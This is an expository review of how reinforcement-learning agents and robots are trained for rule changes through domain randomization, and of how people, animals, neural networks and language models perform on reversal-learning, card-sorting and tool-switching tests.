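An agent learns to infer which rules are in force only if the rules vary during training. Designers usually vary them through domain randomization, or training one policy in many versions of a simulator. Roboticists adopted the method because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, but it can also prepare an agent for some rule changes.

### Choosing what to vary

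Designers first choose which properties vary, such as friction, weight or the delay between a command and a movement. They then set a range for each property and decide how often to draw new values, usually once at the start of each episode. Training looks for the single policy with the highest average return over all the variants:

maximize E[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is a randomly drawn variant and J(π, ξ) is the return of policy π in that variant. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that designers usually match the simulator to the real system as closely as they can before randomizing it, so that the ranges are likely to include the real system.

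Randomizing simulated training images can greatly reduce a network's error on real ones. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a neural network on simulated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Without randomization, its error was about 4° in simulation and 129° on a real cube. Randomizing the images changed these errors to about 7° and 8°.

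How often each variant appears also matters. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a walking robot with an arm to cope with weak motors, found that sampling motor strengths uniformly produced too few cases of near-total failure. It therefore gradually raises the share of these cases from 0 to 30% during training.

### Compromising or telling variants apart

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. If two variants look the same but need different actions, it can't reliably choose the right action in both. A policy with memory can use the results of its earlier actions to tell them apart.

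Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a minimal example. The agent has to bring a number x to zero, and at each step

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ

where u is the agent's action. In one variant a is 1.1 and in the other it is −1.1. If the agent does nothing, x grows by 10% per step in both, but in the second variant it also changes sign every time.

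If the agent uses a memoryless rule, u = kx, each step multiplies x by a + k, so x shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first variant and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second. No value of k works for both, and with the compromise k = 0, x grows in both.

One step of memory solves the problem. If the agent uses uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁ and starts at 10, the values are 10, 11, 10, 8.7, 7.5 in the first variant and 10, −11, 10, −8.7, 7.5 in the second. The previous value has the same sign as the current one in the first variant and the opposite sign in the second, so the same formula pushes the next value toward zero in both.

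Robots face the same difficulty. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) notes that earlier memoryless policies learned robust strategies but had limited ability to adapt when reality differed from the simulator.

Chen and colleagues prove that, over an episode of H steps, the policy with memory that has the best average return across M variants loses at most D√(M³H) compared with the best policy for the real environment, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. D is an upper bound on the average time the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as the episode gets longer, whereas a memoryless policy in the worst case keeps losing at a constant rate.

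The proof assumes that the real environment is one of the M variants and stays the same throughout the episode. It also assumes that the agent can always recover from a mistake. If stepping into lava ends the episode, the agent can't use that test to learn which variant it is in.

### The Rubik's cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues trained a policy with memory, entirely in simulation, to solve a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Standard software computed which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers.

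Instead of choosing the ranges by hand, the team used automatic domain randomization:

1. Start with a single environment, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter, set it to the lower or upper limit of its current range, and draw the others at random.
3. Test the policy there. Once there are enough results for that limit, widen the range if the average is above a high threshold, and narrow it if the average is below a low one.
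4. Repeat this throughout training.

By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Widening the ranges gradually was important. In a simpler task, turning a block to a given orientation, policies that faced wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and those with the widest ranges learned the slowest.

The researchers also tested the block task on the real hand, with ten trials per policy and a maximum of 50 successes per trial. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 successes, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A policy trained for much longer averaged 32.0. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy, trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, completed a full 26-turn sequence in two of ten trials when sensors inside the cube reported the positions of its faces. It never did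 so with cameras alone.

The team timed the policy in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each to find out whether it was adapting. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. After the 10th and 30th flips, they interfered in one of three ways.

Erasing the policy's memory made the next flip slower, but later flips got faster again. The physics had not changed, so the memory must have held something useful. The delay was shorter than at the start of a trial, partly because the cube was already in a good position in the hand.

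When the researchers changed the physics without resetting the memory, the times also rose and fell, but the policy failed more often than after a memory reset. They suggest that the policy was acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

Failures jumped when a random joint was disabled, then gradually declined. The hand never did quite as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start, which itself never matched an intact hand. The hand whose joint broke partway through may have relied too heavily on early evidence, or it may have had less time to learn about the fault.

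The average times include only trials that reached all 50 flips, which keeps the mix of environments the same from the first flip to the last. This leaves out every trial in which the change made the hand fail, so the failure rates, which the team reports separately, are just as important.

The memory also held information about the cube's size. A small network predicted from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%, barely better than guessing, probably because mass matters less for this task.

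### Robots that lose a motor or a leg

Later work has applied the approach to robots that get damaged while walking. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) cut the power to motors at a random moment in each training episode, so the policy trains on the change itself as well as its aftermath. During training, the network that estimates returns is given which joint has failed, but the policy has to infer this from the robot's recent movements. The policy can also adjust how quickly the robot steps. They tested it on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with a real 68 kg four-legged robot.

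*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. The policy's memory can span many seconds and includes earlier falls. On ten simulated models of existing robots that it had never controlled, it covered 96% of the distance to a goal on average, or 98% after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot covered 99%.

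When the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot controlled by LocoFormer, the robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling once the wheels were free again. LocoFormer also learned to walk on a robot whose lower legs the researchers had cut off, after seven to eight seconds according to the text and "tens of seconds" according to a caption. The paper doesn't give success rates for these demonstrations.

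### Dynamic Context Scheduling

Changing a physical parameter only between episodes teaches an agent that the rules stay fixed within an episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, August 2026) tested training in which the parameter also varies within each episode. The schedules include smooth waves, steady drift, random walks, sudden jumps, and stretches of constant values with abrupt switches between them.

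The experiments used PPO agents on three tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the pole's length varied. In BipedalWalker and CarRacing, the position of a weight attached to the walker or car varied. Only some agents could see the parameter's current value. The table compares ordinary training, which keeps the parameter fixed within each episode, with the best schedule for each case. Scores are averages that exclude the top and bottom quarters of results, and the tests include parameter values outside the training range.

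| Task | Hidden: fixed | Hidden: best schedule | Visible: fixed | Visible: best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 410 | 463 | 429 | 468 |
| BipedalWalker | 92 | 131 | 31 | 151 |
| CarRacing, weight moved sideways | 104 | 592 | −86 | −35 |
| CarRacing, weight moved lengthwise | 522 | 603 | −81 | −7 |

The best schedule beat ordinary training every time, but many others did not. When the car's weight moved lengthwise and the agent couldn't see its position, only three of nine schedules beat ordinary training. In BipedalWalker with the position hidden, cosine annealing (a smooth drift from one value to another) scored 50 and the random walk scored 76, compared with 92 for ordinary training. CarRacing agents that could see the parameter failed by the end of training with every schedule.

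Mráz and Biedenkapp selected each schedule's settings by its score on the same test conditions, which probably inflated the schedules' scores. Some of the schedules' advantage also came from avoiding a decline late in training. If each CarRacing agent with a hidden, lengthwise weight is judged at its best point in training instead of its last, ordinary training scores 834 and the best schedule scores 812.

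It is unclear why schedules help. CartPole agents visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of the possible states under every method, so broader exploration doesn't explain the benefit. Running eight environments in parallel, which added variety to each update, made no consistent difference. The researchers conclude that the order of events within an episode keeps the policy from becoming too specialized.

The tests, unlike the training, held the parameter fixed for the whole episode. The results therefore show that changing the rules during training can improve performance under unfamiliar but stable rules, but not that the agents can handle a change partway through an episode. The CartPole and BipedalWalker policies also had no memory with which to notice such a change.

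### Training for the worst case

Domain randomization can accept failure in a rare variant if the policy does well enough in the common ones. Robust reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the best result in its worst variant:

maximize over π the minimum over ξ in U of J(π, ξ)

U is the set of rule variants the designers want to guard against. Training often uses an adversary that searches for the most damaging conditions.

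Suppose that 95% of floors are dry and 5% are icy. A robot that runs gets a reward of 1 on dry floors and 0 on ice, while a cautious one gets 0.7 on both. Domain randomization trains the robot to run, because running has the higher average reward, 0.95. Robust training makes it cautious, because its lowest reward is then 0.7 rather than 0. According to Mráz and Biedenkapp, the main drawback of robust methods is that a policy trained for the worst case tends to do poorly in ordinary conditions.

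Memory can reduce this conflict. A robot that takes a few cautious steps to test the floor, then runs only if it is dry, might earn 0.98 on dry floors and still earn 0.7 on ice. That is as good as constant caution in the worst case and much better on average.

Worst-case training makes sense when a single failure could destroy the robot. But it protects only against variants in U, and the designers have to decide how wide to make U. If U includes conditions in which no policy can succeed, the worst case is equally bad for every policy, so training can't improve it. Fujinami and colleagues say that worst-case methods may not scale well to complex systems, whereas averaging over random variants is practical even for those systems.

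### Where broad training falls short

The most obvious limit is a change outside the training range. OpenAI's earlier block-turning policy averaged 18.8 successes in its first tests on the real hand, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it after modifying the hardware. The later policy with automatic ranges did better on the same modified hardware. The cube policy could still make several turns with a rubber glove on the hand or some fingers tied together, but the team did not measure how much these disturbances reduced its performance.

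Wider ranges also have drawbacks. In Chen and colleagues' bound for continuous parameters, the main term is divided by the probability of drawing a variant close to the real one. If designers double the ranges of ten independent parameters, that probability falls by a factor of about 1,000. A real policy need not get worse that quickly, because the bound describes only the worst case. Mráz and Biedenkapp warn that variants with opposite solutions can cause a more direct problem by making an agent unlearn good behaviour.

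The loss of peak performance is sometimes small. LocoFormer came within three percentage points of the specialists, though training it took 500 times as much computation as training a single specialist. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) trained one policy to imitate four experts, one for the intact robot and three for different amputations. On the intact robot, the combined policy travelled about as far as the original policy, with no statistically significant difference.

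Some changes are also much easier to randomize than others. Friction is a single number in a simulator, so automatic domain randomization can widen its range a little at a time. Somebody has to think of and program a rule that a door now needs two keys, because the algorithm can't add new kinds of rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in LocoFormer, which trains on robots from a hand-designed generator, and suggest that language models might create training tasks in future.

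An agent can miss a change even if its training covered it. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* shows that an agent can't use its memory to detect a fault in a motor that its current behaviour never uses.

### Does preparation count as adaptation?

Researchers disagree about what success on prepared variants proves. Under Balloch's definition, a change is novel only if the agent could not have anticipated it. Another motor failure is therefore not novel to a robot that has practised with thousands of them. Its designers foresaw the fault, and the robot only has to use its memory to identify which familiar case has occurred. A high score then reflects how well the designers chose the variants more than how the agent would handle one they had missed.

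The opposing argument is that an agent trained this way is still adapting, because all quick adaptation depends on earlier learning. People who cope with a new house rule in *Monopoly* have played many games, and few would say that they aren't adapting. The agent also doesn't know when a change will come or which one it will be, so it still has to notice the effects and respond. LocoFormer learned to walk with locked knees and with missing lower legs, though its training included neither.

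However, it is debatable how new those changes were. LocoFormer's training varied the robots' proportions, the range of their joints and how strongly their motors responded. A locked knee is an extreme case of restricted joint range, so the policy went beyond its training examples, but it was handling a more extreme version of a change it had already trained on.

A robot can also prepare options in advance and choose between them using evidence it collects after damage. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) describes a method in which a damaged robot briefly tries out different gaits, or ways of walking. It uses stored records of how each gait performs when repeated to guide its choices.

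An operator who expects worn motors and slippery floors has little reason to care whether an agent adapts to them or was already robust to them, as long as it works. The difference matters when predicting how an agent will handle a change nobody thought of. Such a prediction needs a test in which people outside the project choose entire kinds of change after training has finished. If the same policy did worse on that test with its memory repeatedly erased, it had been using what it learned after the change. If it did just as well, training had already made it robust.

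## Reversal learning and set shifting in people, animals and machines

Psychologists have tested how people and animals respond to unannounced rule changes since at least the 1940s. The participant usually just chooses between two pictures or four cards, which is far simpler than a robot learning to walk after losing a leg. This makes it easier to see whether a participant has missed the change, is sticking to the old rule or can't find the new one. Researchers now give some of the same tests to neural networks and language models and compare their scores with people's.

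### The tests, trial by trial

In reversal learning, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options, and the better and worse options swap without warning. In the deterministic version, one option is always rewarded and the other never is. A single missing reward therefore proves that the options have swapped, and the best strategy is "win–stay, lose–shift", which means repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that wasn't.

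In probabilistic reversal learning, the better option gives a reward only most of the time, so a missing reward may just be bad luck. *Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure* describes a typical procedure, used with autistic participants. Two identical animals appear at different places on a screen, and the participant picks one. The correct place yields a coin 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. Once the participant chooses correctly on 8 of 10 consecutive trials, the correct place switches, and the participant has up to 50 trials to reach 8 out of 10 again.

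The number of trials this takes is the "trials to criterion". The study also separates two kinds of error after the switch. A perseverative error is continuing to choose the old place, and a regressive error is returning to it after finding the new one, despite feedback that the new choice was right.

In Harry Harlow's experiments, from the same decade as the first card-sorting tests, a monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The objects changed places at random over six trials, and then two new objects replaced them. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn each pair. In later blocks, according to *Structure learning in action*, they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time. They had learned that one object in each pair always hid food and the other never did, so they could tell which was which after a single choice. Harlow called this a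 "learning set".

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg published in 1948, participants match each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. They aren't told which rule applies, only whether each match is right or wrong. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, perhaps from colour to shape. Continuing to match by colour is then a perseverative error. An error after several correct matches, while the rule still holds, is a "failure to maintain set".

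Other tests separate shifts within a dimension from shifts between dimensions. Suppose every picture shows a shape with a line drawn across it, and only the shape matters. In an intradimensional shift, new shapes and lines appear but shape still matters. In an extradimensional shift, the lines matter instead. Someone who has learned to attend to shapes should find the first shift easy and the second hard.

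Distinguishing reversals from shifts between dimensions is useful because damage to different brain areas impairs each one. In 1996, Dias, Robbins and Roberts found that marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex had trouble shifting between dimensions, while those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had trouble with reversals. A good reversal score is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to shift sets.

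### What healthy adults score

Scores depend heavily on task settings, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable. The table draws on three recent studies. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested reversals. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) gave a 64-card sorting test to 30 adults aged 20 to 35. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave 11 adults aged 18 to 29 a shorter version, in which the rule changes after five correct matches in a row.

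| Test and source | Settings | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reversal (Sang and colleagues) | Options pay 100% and 0%; 32 people | Switched after 96% of missing rewards |
| Probabilistic reversal (Sang and colleagues) | Options pay 75% and 25%; 37 people | Chose the better option on 71.6% of trials |
| Card sorting (Hao and colleagues) | Rule changes after 10 correct in a row | 4.73 rules completed, 6.87 perseverative errors, 2.80 other errors |
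| Short card sorting (Haznitrama and colleagues) | Rule changes after 5 correct in a row | Score of 0.815 with text descriptions, 0.786 with pictures |

People's score of 71.6% in the probabilistic task was close to the best that a simple strategy achieved. Sang and colleagues compared strategies that switch after a fixed number of unrewarded trials in a row. The best, which switches after two, chose the better option on 73.9% of trials. People did slightly worse than this strategy just before reversals and slightly better two trials after them, which suggests that they were a little too quick to switch. In a second dataset with the same odds, people chose the better option on only 64.1% of trials, but the same strategy did so on only 65.7%.

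Most perseverative errors in card sorting are unavoidable. Nobody can know that the rule has changed until the old one fails, and that first failure counts as a perseverative error. Hao and colleagues' participants completed 4.73 rules and made 6.87 perseverative errors on average, so nearly five of those errors were unavoidable and only about two were avoidable.

### Learning values or inferring a flip

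One explanation of reversal learning is that people gradually adjust how much they expect from each option. The Rescorla–Wagner model, the standard version of this idea, updates the value V of the chosen option after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α determines how far one outcome moves the estimate of an option's value. Suppose two options give a reward 75% and 25% of the time, and a learner with α = 0.1 has learned both values correctly. After a reversal, its estimate for the formerly better option falls towards 0.25 but, on average, never below it. Its estimate for the other option is still 0.25, so the learner will switch only through chance or exploration. If it also raises its estimate for one option whenever it lowers the other, the two estimates cross after about seven trials.

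A learner that averages all its past rewards reverses more slowly the longer it has trained, but animals don't reliably behave this way. In 1953 Reid reported that rats with extra training on the original problem reversed sooner, although later experiments gave mixed results.

Alternatively, people may infer which hidden rule is in force, as in the key-and-hammer puzzle. Suppose the better option flips on 10% of trials. After a long run of rewards, the probability that the other option will be better on the next trial is 14%. It rises to 37% after one missing reward and 61% after two, so the learner should switch after the second. A missing reward from one option is also evidence for the other, so the learner can update its estimate of the other option without trying it first.

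The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a high learning rate can produce equally fast switches. Sang and colleagues found that a Rescorla–Wagner variant best described people's choices in the probabilistic task. In *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference*, a model that infers hidden states beat three Rescorla–Wagner models and a simple switching rule.

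The studies used different tasks and compared different sets of models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Judging by its name, Sang and colleagues' winning model also seems to update the two options in opposite directions, which makes it behave more like a model that infers a hidden rule. But the older-adults study included a variant that updated linked values together, and the inference model fitted better than that variant.

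People may also infer hidden rules differently when they act than when they only watch. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* describes an experiment in which 24 adults saw sequences of tilted bars from one of two decks. In one condition they judged which deck the bars came from, and in the other they pressed a key to draw from a target deck. The hidden state flipped unpredictably in both. People's beliefs were more stable when they were drawing the cards themselves. Tests in which people only watch may therefore overestimate how readily they change their minds when acting.

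Some people may also anticipate reversals. If the options swap about every 20 trials, a run of 19 successes is a reason to expect a change. *Predicting change* describes a model that represents the typical time between reversals. Some experimenters vary the number of correct choices before a reversal to prevent anticipation.

### People and macaques on the same reversals

Sang and colleagues also gave the deterministic task to three macaques over 207 sessions. The macaques switched after 71% of missing rewards, compared with 96% for people. People typically made one error and recovered at once, while the macaques adjusted over several trials. Win–stay, lose–shift best described people's choices, and the same Rescorla–Wagner variant as before best described the macaques' choices.

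The 207 sessions came from only three animals, which makes the difference between the species less certain. Other monkeys, including Harlow's, have learned from a single trial. In *Different types of uncertainty distinguished by monkey prefrontal neurons*, two monkeys chose at chance on the first trial of each block, when they could only guess, and were right over 90% of the time on the second. They did worse on the second trial if the first had been an error, so they too seem to have found staying with a choice easier than shifting.

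Sang and colleagues argue that the macaques' brains contained information their behaviour didn't reflect. They recorded brain activity related to reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards, and trained a classifier to predict the best next action from that activity. The classifier was right 86% of the time, compared with 63% by chance, and near reversals it usually did better than the animals.

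This finding doesn't show that the macaques knew what to do, because the best action in this task follows directly from the last choice and whether it was rewarded. A classifier that detects surprise has most of the information it needs, even if the animal never worked out that the options had swapped. The finding still fits the broader distinction between detecting a change and adapting to it.

### Expected uncertainty, unexpected uncertainty and volatility

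A person who knows that the better option is rewarded only 75% of the time expects some disappointments. In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005), Yu and Dayan called this expected uncertainty. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the results differ so much from what the person believes that the belief is probably wrong. Three missing rewards in a row would be ordinary in a task that gives rewards half the time, but would suggest that something had changed in a task that gives them 99% of the time. Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty.

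How often the rules change also affects how fast people learn. In *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World*, Behrens and colleagues (2007) had people choose between two options whose odds held steady in some periods and changed repeatedly in others. Learning rates fitted to people's choices were higher in the volatile periods, which makes sense because old results go out of date sooner when the odds keep changing. Activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked the volatility that an ideal statistical learner would have estimated.

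Change-point models, which Nassar and colleagues helped develop, let the learning rate vary from one trial to the next instead of between periods. In the experiment with the hidden cannon, the learning rate would be

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the probability that the cannon's aim has just jumped, and τ is how uncertain the person is about its aim relative to the scatter of individual shots. If τ is 0.1, an ordinary shot moves the estimate by 10% of the error. A shot so far off that Ω is 0.9 moves it by 91% of the error. The learning rate then falls as new shots make the new aim clearer. In the oddball condition, where a wild shot doesn't help predict the next one, a large surprise should lower the learning rate instead.

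A person's fitted learning rate can rise in volatile periods even if their brain doesn't adjust a learning rate. Someone who inferred hidden flips would also respond more strongly to each result in those periods, so a Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to their choices would give a higher α. An experiment with an artificial network shows this.

### A recurrent network that learns to reverse

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that one learning system in the brain trains another. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex over many tasks. The trained prefrontal network can then learn a new task quickly through changes in its activity, without further changes to its connections. This is the same idea as RL².

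To test the idea, they trained small recurrent networks by ordinary reinforcement learning, froze the weights and gave the networks tasks from neuroscience. Each network's inputs included its last action and reward.

In the volatility test, the better option was rewarded 75% of the time for 100 trials. In a separate volatile stretch of 100 trials, the two options' reward probabilities, 80% and 20%, swapped every 25 trials. The frozen network had no adjustable learning rate, but a Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to its choices gave higher learning rates in the volatile stretch, as it had for people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility. The fitted rates were thousands of times larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 used to train the network.

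Another simulation copied a reversal experiment with monkeys. A target appeared on the left or right, and only one side yielded juice. After a monkey found that one side's value had changed, its dopamine response to the other side also changed, before it had experienced that side's new value. The network's prediction errors showed the same pattern, and its internal activity switched between two clusters, one for each rule. This looks like inference, though a learner that updates the two values in opposite directions would produce the same result.

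In 14 of 50 training runs on a version of Harlow's task with images, the network came to learn each new pair from a single trial. The published learning curve averages only those 14 runs.

Before the volatility test, the network had also trained on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials, or 8 million choices, in which the odds flipped and the rate of flipping changed. Its success shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network that adapts quickly to reversals if training includes them. It doesn't show how the network would handle a kind of change that was absent from its training.

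Some later evidence from animals fits the theory. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes work by Hattori and colleagues on reversal learning over many sessions. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

### Language models sorting cards

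Two studies published a month apart in 2025 reached opposite conclusions about how well language models do at card sorting compared with people. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* found that every model it tested was much less accurate than people, and that accuracy didn't improve when a rule stayed in force longer. Hao and colleagues found that models matched or beat people.

The prompt may explain much of the difference. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* asked models to reply with the number of a card. Hao and colleagues tried both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered directly from text descriptions, it completed an average of 0.5 rules. When it reasoned first, it completed 5.0, with 6.30 perseverative errors. Reasoning first also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.4 rules to 4.8 and GPT-4o from 0.3 to 4.6. People completed 4.73 rules.

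The models also did better when the instructions stated that the rule would never combine colour, shape and number. Without that statement, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5.0 to 4.7.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models. For each rule, the score is 5 divided by the number of cards the player needed to get five in a row right, or zero if the player never did. The table shows average scores for the easier version, which has three possible rules. Models always saw a record of their earlier choices and the feedback, so it is fairest to compare them with people who also saw one.

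| Player | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, with a record | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| People, without a record | 0.815 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.861 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.107 |
| o4-mini | 0.789 | 0.347 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.773 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.420 |

A perfect score of 1 is practically impossible because, after each rule change, a player has to make one error to discover it and then guess between the two remaining rules. Ideal play would average about 0.79 if no card matched another on two features at once, but some do, so luck can push the score higher. The leading models and people are therefore close to the ceiling, and the small differences between them mean little, especially with three runs per model.

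The low scores are more informative, though they have different causes. Grok 4.1 Fast needed about 38 cards to complete the first rule when the cards were shown as pictures, compared with six when they were described in text. This problem appeared before any rule changed, so it isn't a failure to shift. GLM-4.5V did have trouble shifting in the harder text version, which adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. It completed the first rule as quickly as GPT-5 but finished only three of the eight rules. On 68% of the turns when feedback had already ruled out at least one rule, it went back to a rule it should have eliminated.

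Qwen3-VL-235B failed in another way on the easier text version. After three correct matches in a row under a rule, it got 77% of the later cards under that rule wrong. These failures may need different remedies, but a single score can't distinguish them. Giving models automatic notes on their recent guesses and feedback seemed to help in the harder picture version, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.052).

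### When an agent's tools stop working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) replaced the cards with software tools. An agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of five tools that look equivalent, but only one group works at a time. The working group changes silently after turn 15. After turn 40, each run splits into three branches. In one, nothing changes; in another, the first group works again; and in the third, a group that has never worked starts working. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed over the next 25 turns, averaged over 16 runs.

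| Model | No change | Earlier group works again | New group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 20% of tasks even when nothing changed, so the change accounts for only about 41 percentage points of its 61% failure rate with the new group.

GPT-5.5 did well without really switching. With the new group, only a quarter of its calls went to tools that worked, but it kept calling several groups on each turn, and one of them usually worked. A card-sorting test would prevent this because it allows only one choice per card. Calling several groups is a reasonable response to unreliable tools when there is no penalty for extra calls, as here, but it would be less attractive if calls were slow or expensive.

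Ye also added an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure, a strategy called win–stay, lose–shift. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score jumped from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74. The score rose only slightly for MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32). The first two models could evidently follow the strategy but didn't adopt it unprompted. Since every call to the wrong group fails, the test doesn't show whether the models could tell a real change from an occasional fault.

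A model can also predict people's choices without being able to reverse its own. Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur played a deterministic reversal task by itself 32 times. It shifted away from the old option only weakly and inconsistently, and in some runs it chose that option on every trial to the end, although its training had included a similar task. The study notes that a model that repeats the last choice can predict human reversal data reasonably well, because people repeat their choices on most trials.

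Several of these results are for models that newer ones have surpassed. But a high card-sorting score wouldn't show that the newer models can identify rule changes in other tasks. On AdaExploreBench, where a rule over eight numerical fields changes partway through, GPT-6 Sol identified much less than the full change.

### How good a yardstick people are

Participants are seldom completely unprepared for a rule change. In *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, a study of people with stimulant use disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, the experimenters told everyone beforehand that the correct option would reverse several times and that some negative feedback would be misleading. Haznitrama and colleagues told both people and models that the rule might change. In *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias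 decision behavior* (2026), by contrast, participants knew nothing about the odds or the possibility of a reversal. Because participants had different information, scores from these studies measure different things, even where the tasks are nearly identical.

Even without a warning, only the first rule change in a card-sorting test is a surprise, because anyone who has seen one change will suspect another at the next error. Averages over six or eight rules therefore mostly measure how quickly people shift when they know that the rule can change. That ability is closer to what Wang and colleagues' network had practised than to handling the unforeseen change in Balloch's definition of novelty.

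Animals have to learn the procedure by trial and error. In *Ranking Cognitive Flexibility in a Group Setting of Rhesus Monkeys*, twelve monkeys averaged 23 trials in their first session and 410 in their tenth, as they learned to start trials by touching a photograph. An animal's score after weeks of training isn't equivalent to a person's score after two minutes of instructions. People also have decades of experience with games, schedules and passwords that change.

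Language models may have been trained on descriptions of the tests. The Wisconsin test's three rules, and the advice to try another rule after an error, have been in print for decades. Hao and colleagues checked for this by disguising the cards as alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models did about as well as before, so they probably had not memorized particular cards. But the logic of the test was unchanged, so they could still have been using a strategy from their training data.

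The test is easier still because it has only three possible rules. A player who abandons the failing rule and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. A deployed agent has no such list of candidate rules, and finding the new rule may be much harder than giving up the old one.

There is also no single human level of performance. Hao and colleagues and Haznitrama and colleagues tested only young adults, so "human-level" in these papers means the level of a few dozen healthy people, mostly in their twenties. Older adults do worse on some reversal tasks, and clinicians use card sorting because scores fall with some illnesses and brain injuries. In the study with uninformed participants, having to walk between computers to make each choice biased people's decisions, although the odds were the same.

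A fair comparison would give people and machines the same instructions, practice and record of past choices. Both would see the same cards and make one choice at a time, after a check that they could read the cards. The rules would be new and unpublished, with enough possible rules that guessing would rarely work. Some runs would have no rule change, so that players who switch after every bad result would lose points. Researchers would score the first rule change separately and subtract the errors that even a perfect player has to make.

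Haznitrama and colleagues' experiment with a visible record and Ye's runs without a rule change each meet part of this standard. Prior experience is the only factor researchers cannot equalize. They can report how much practice an artificial agent has had with changing rules, as Wang and colleagues did, but they cannot count how often a 25-year-old has had to drop a rule that stopped working.
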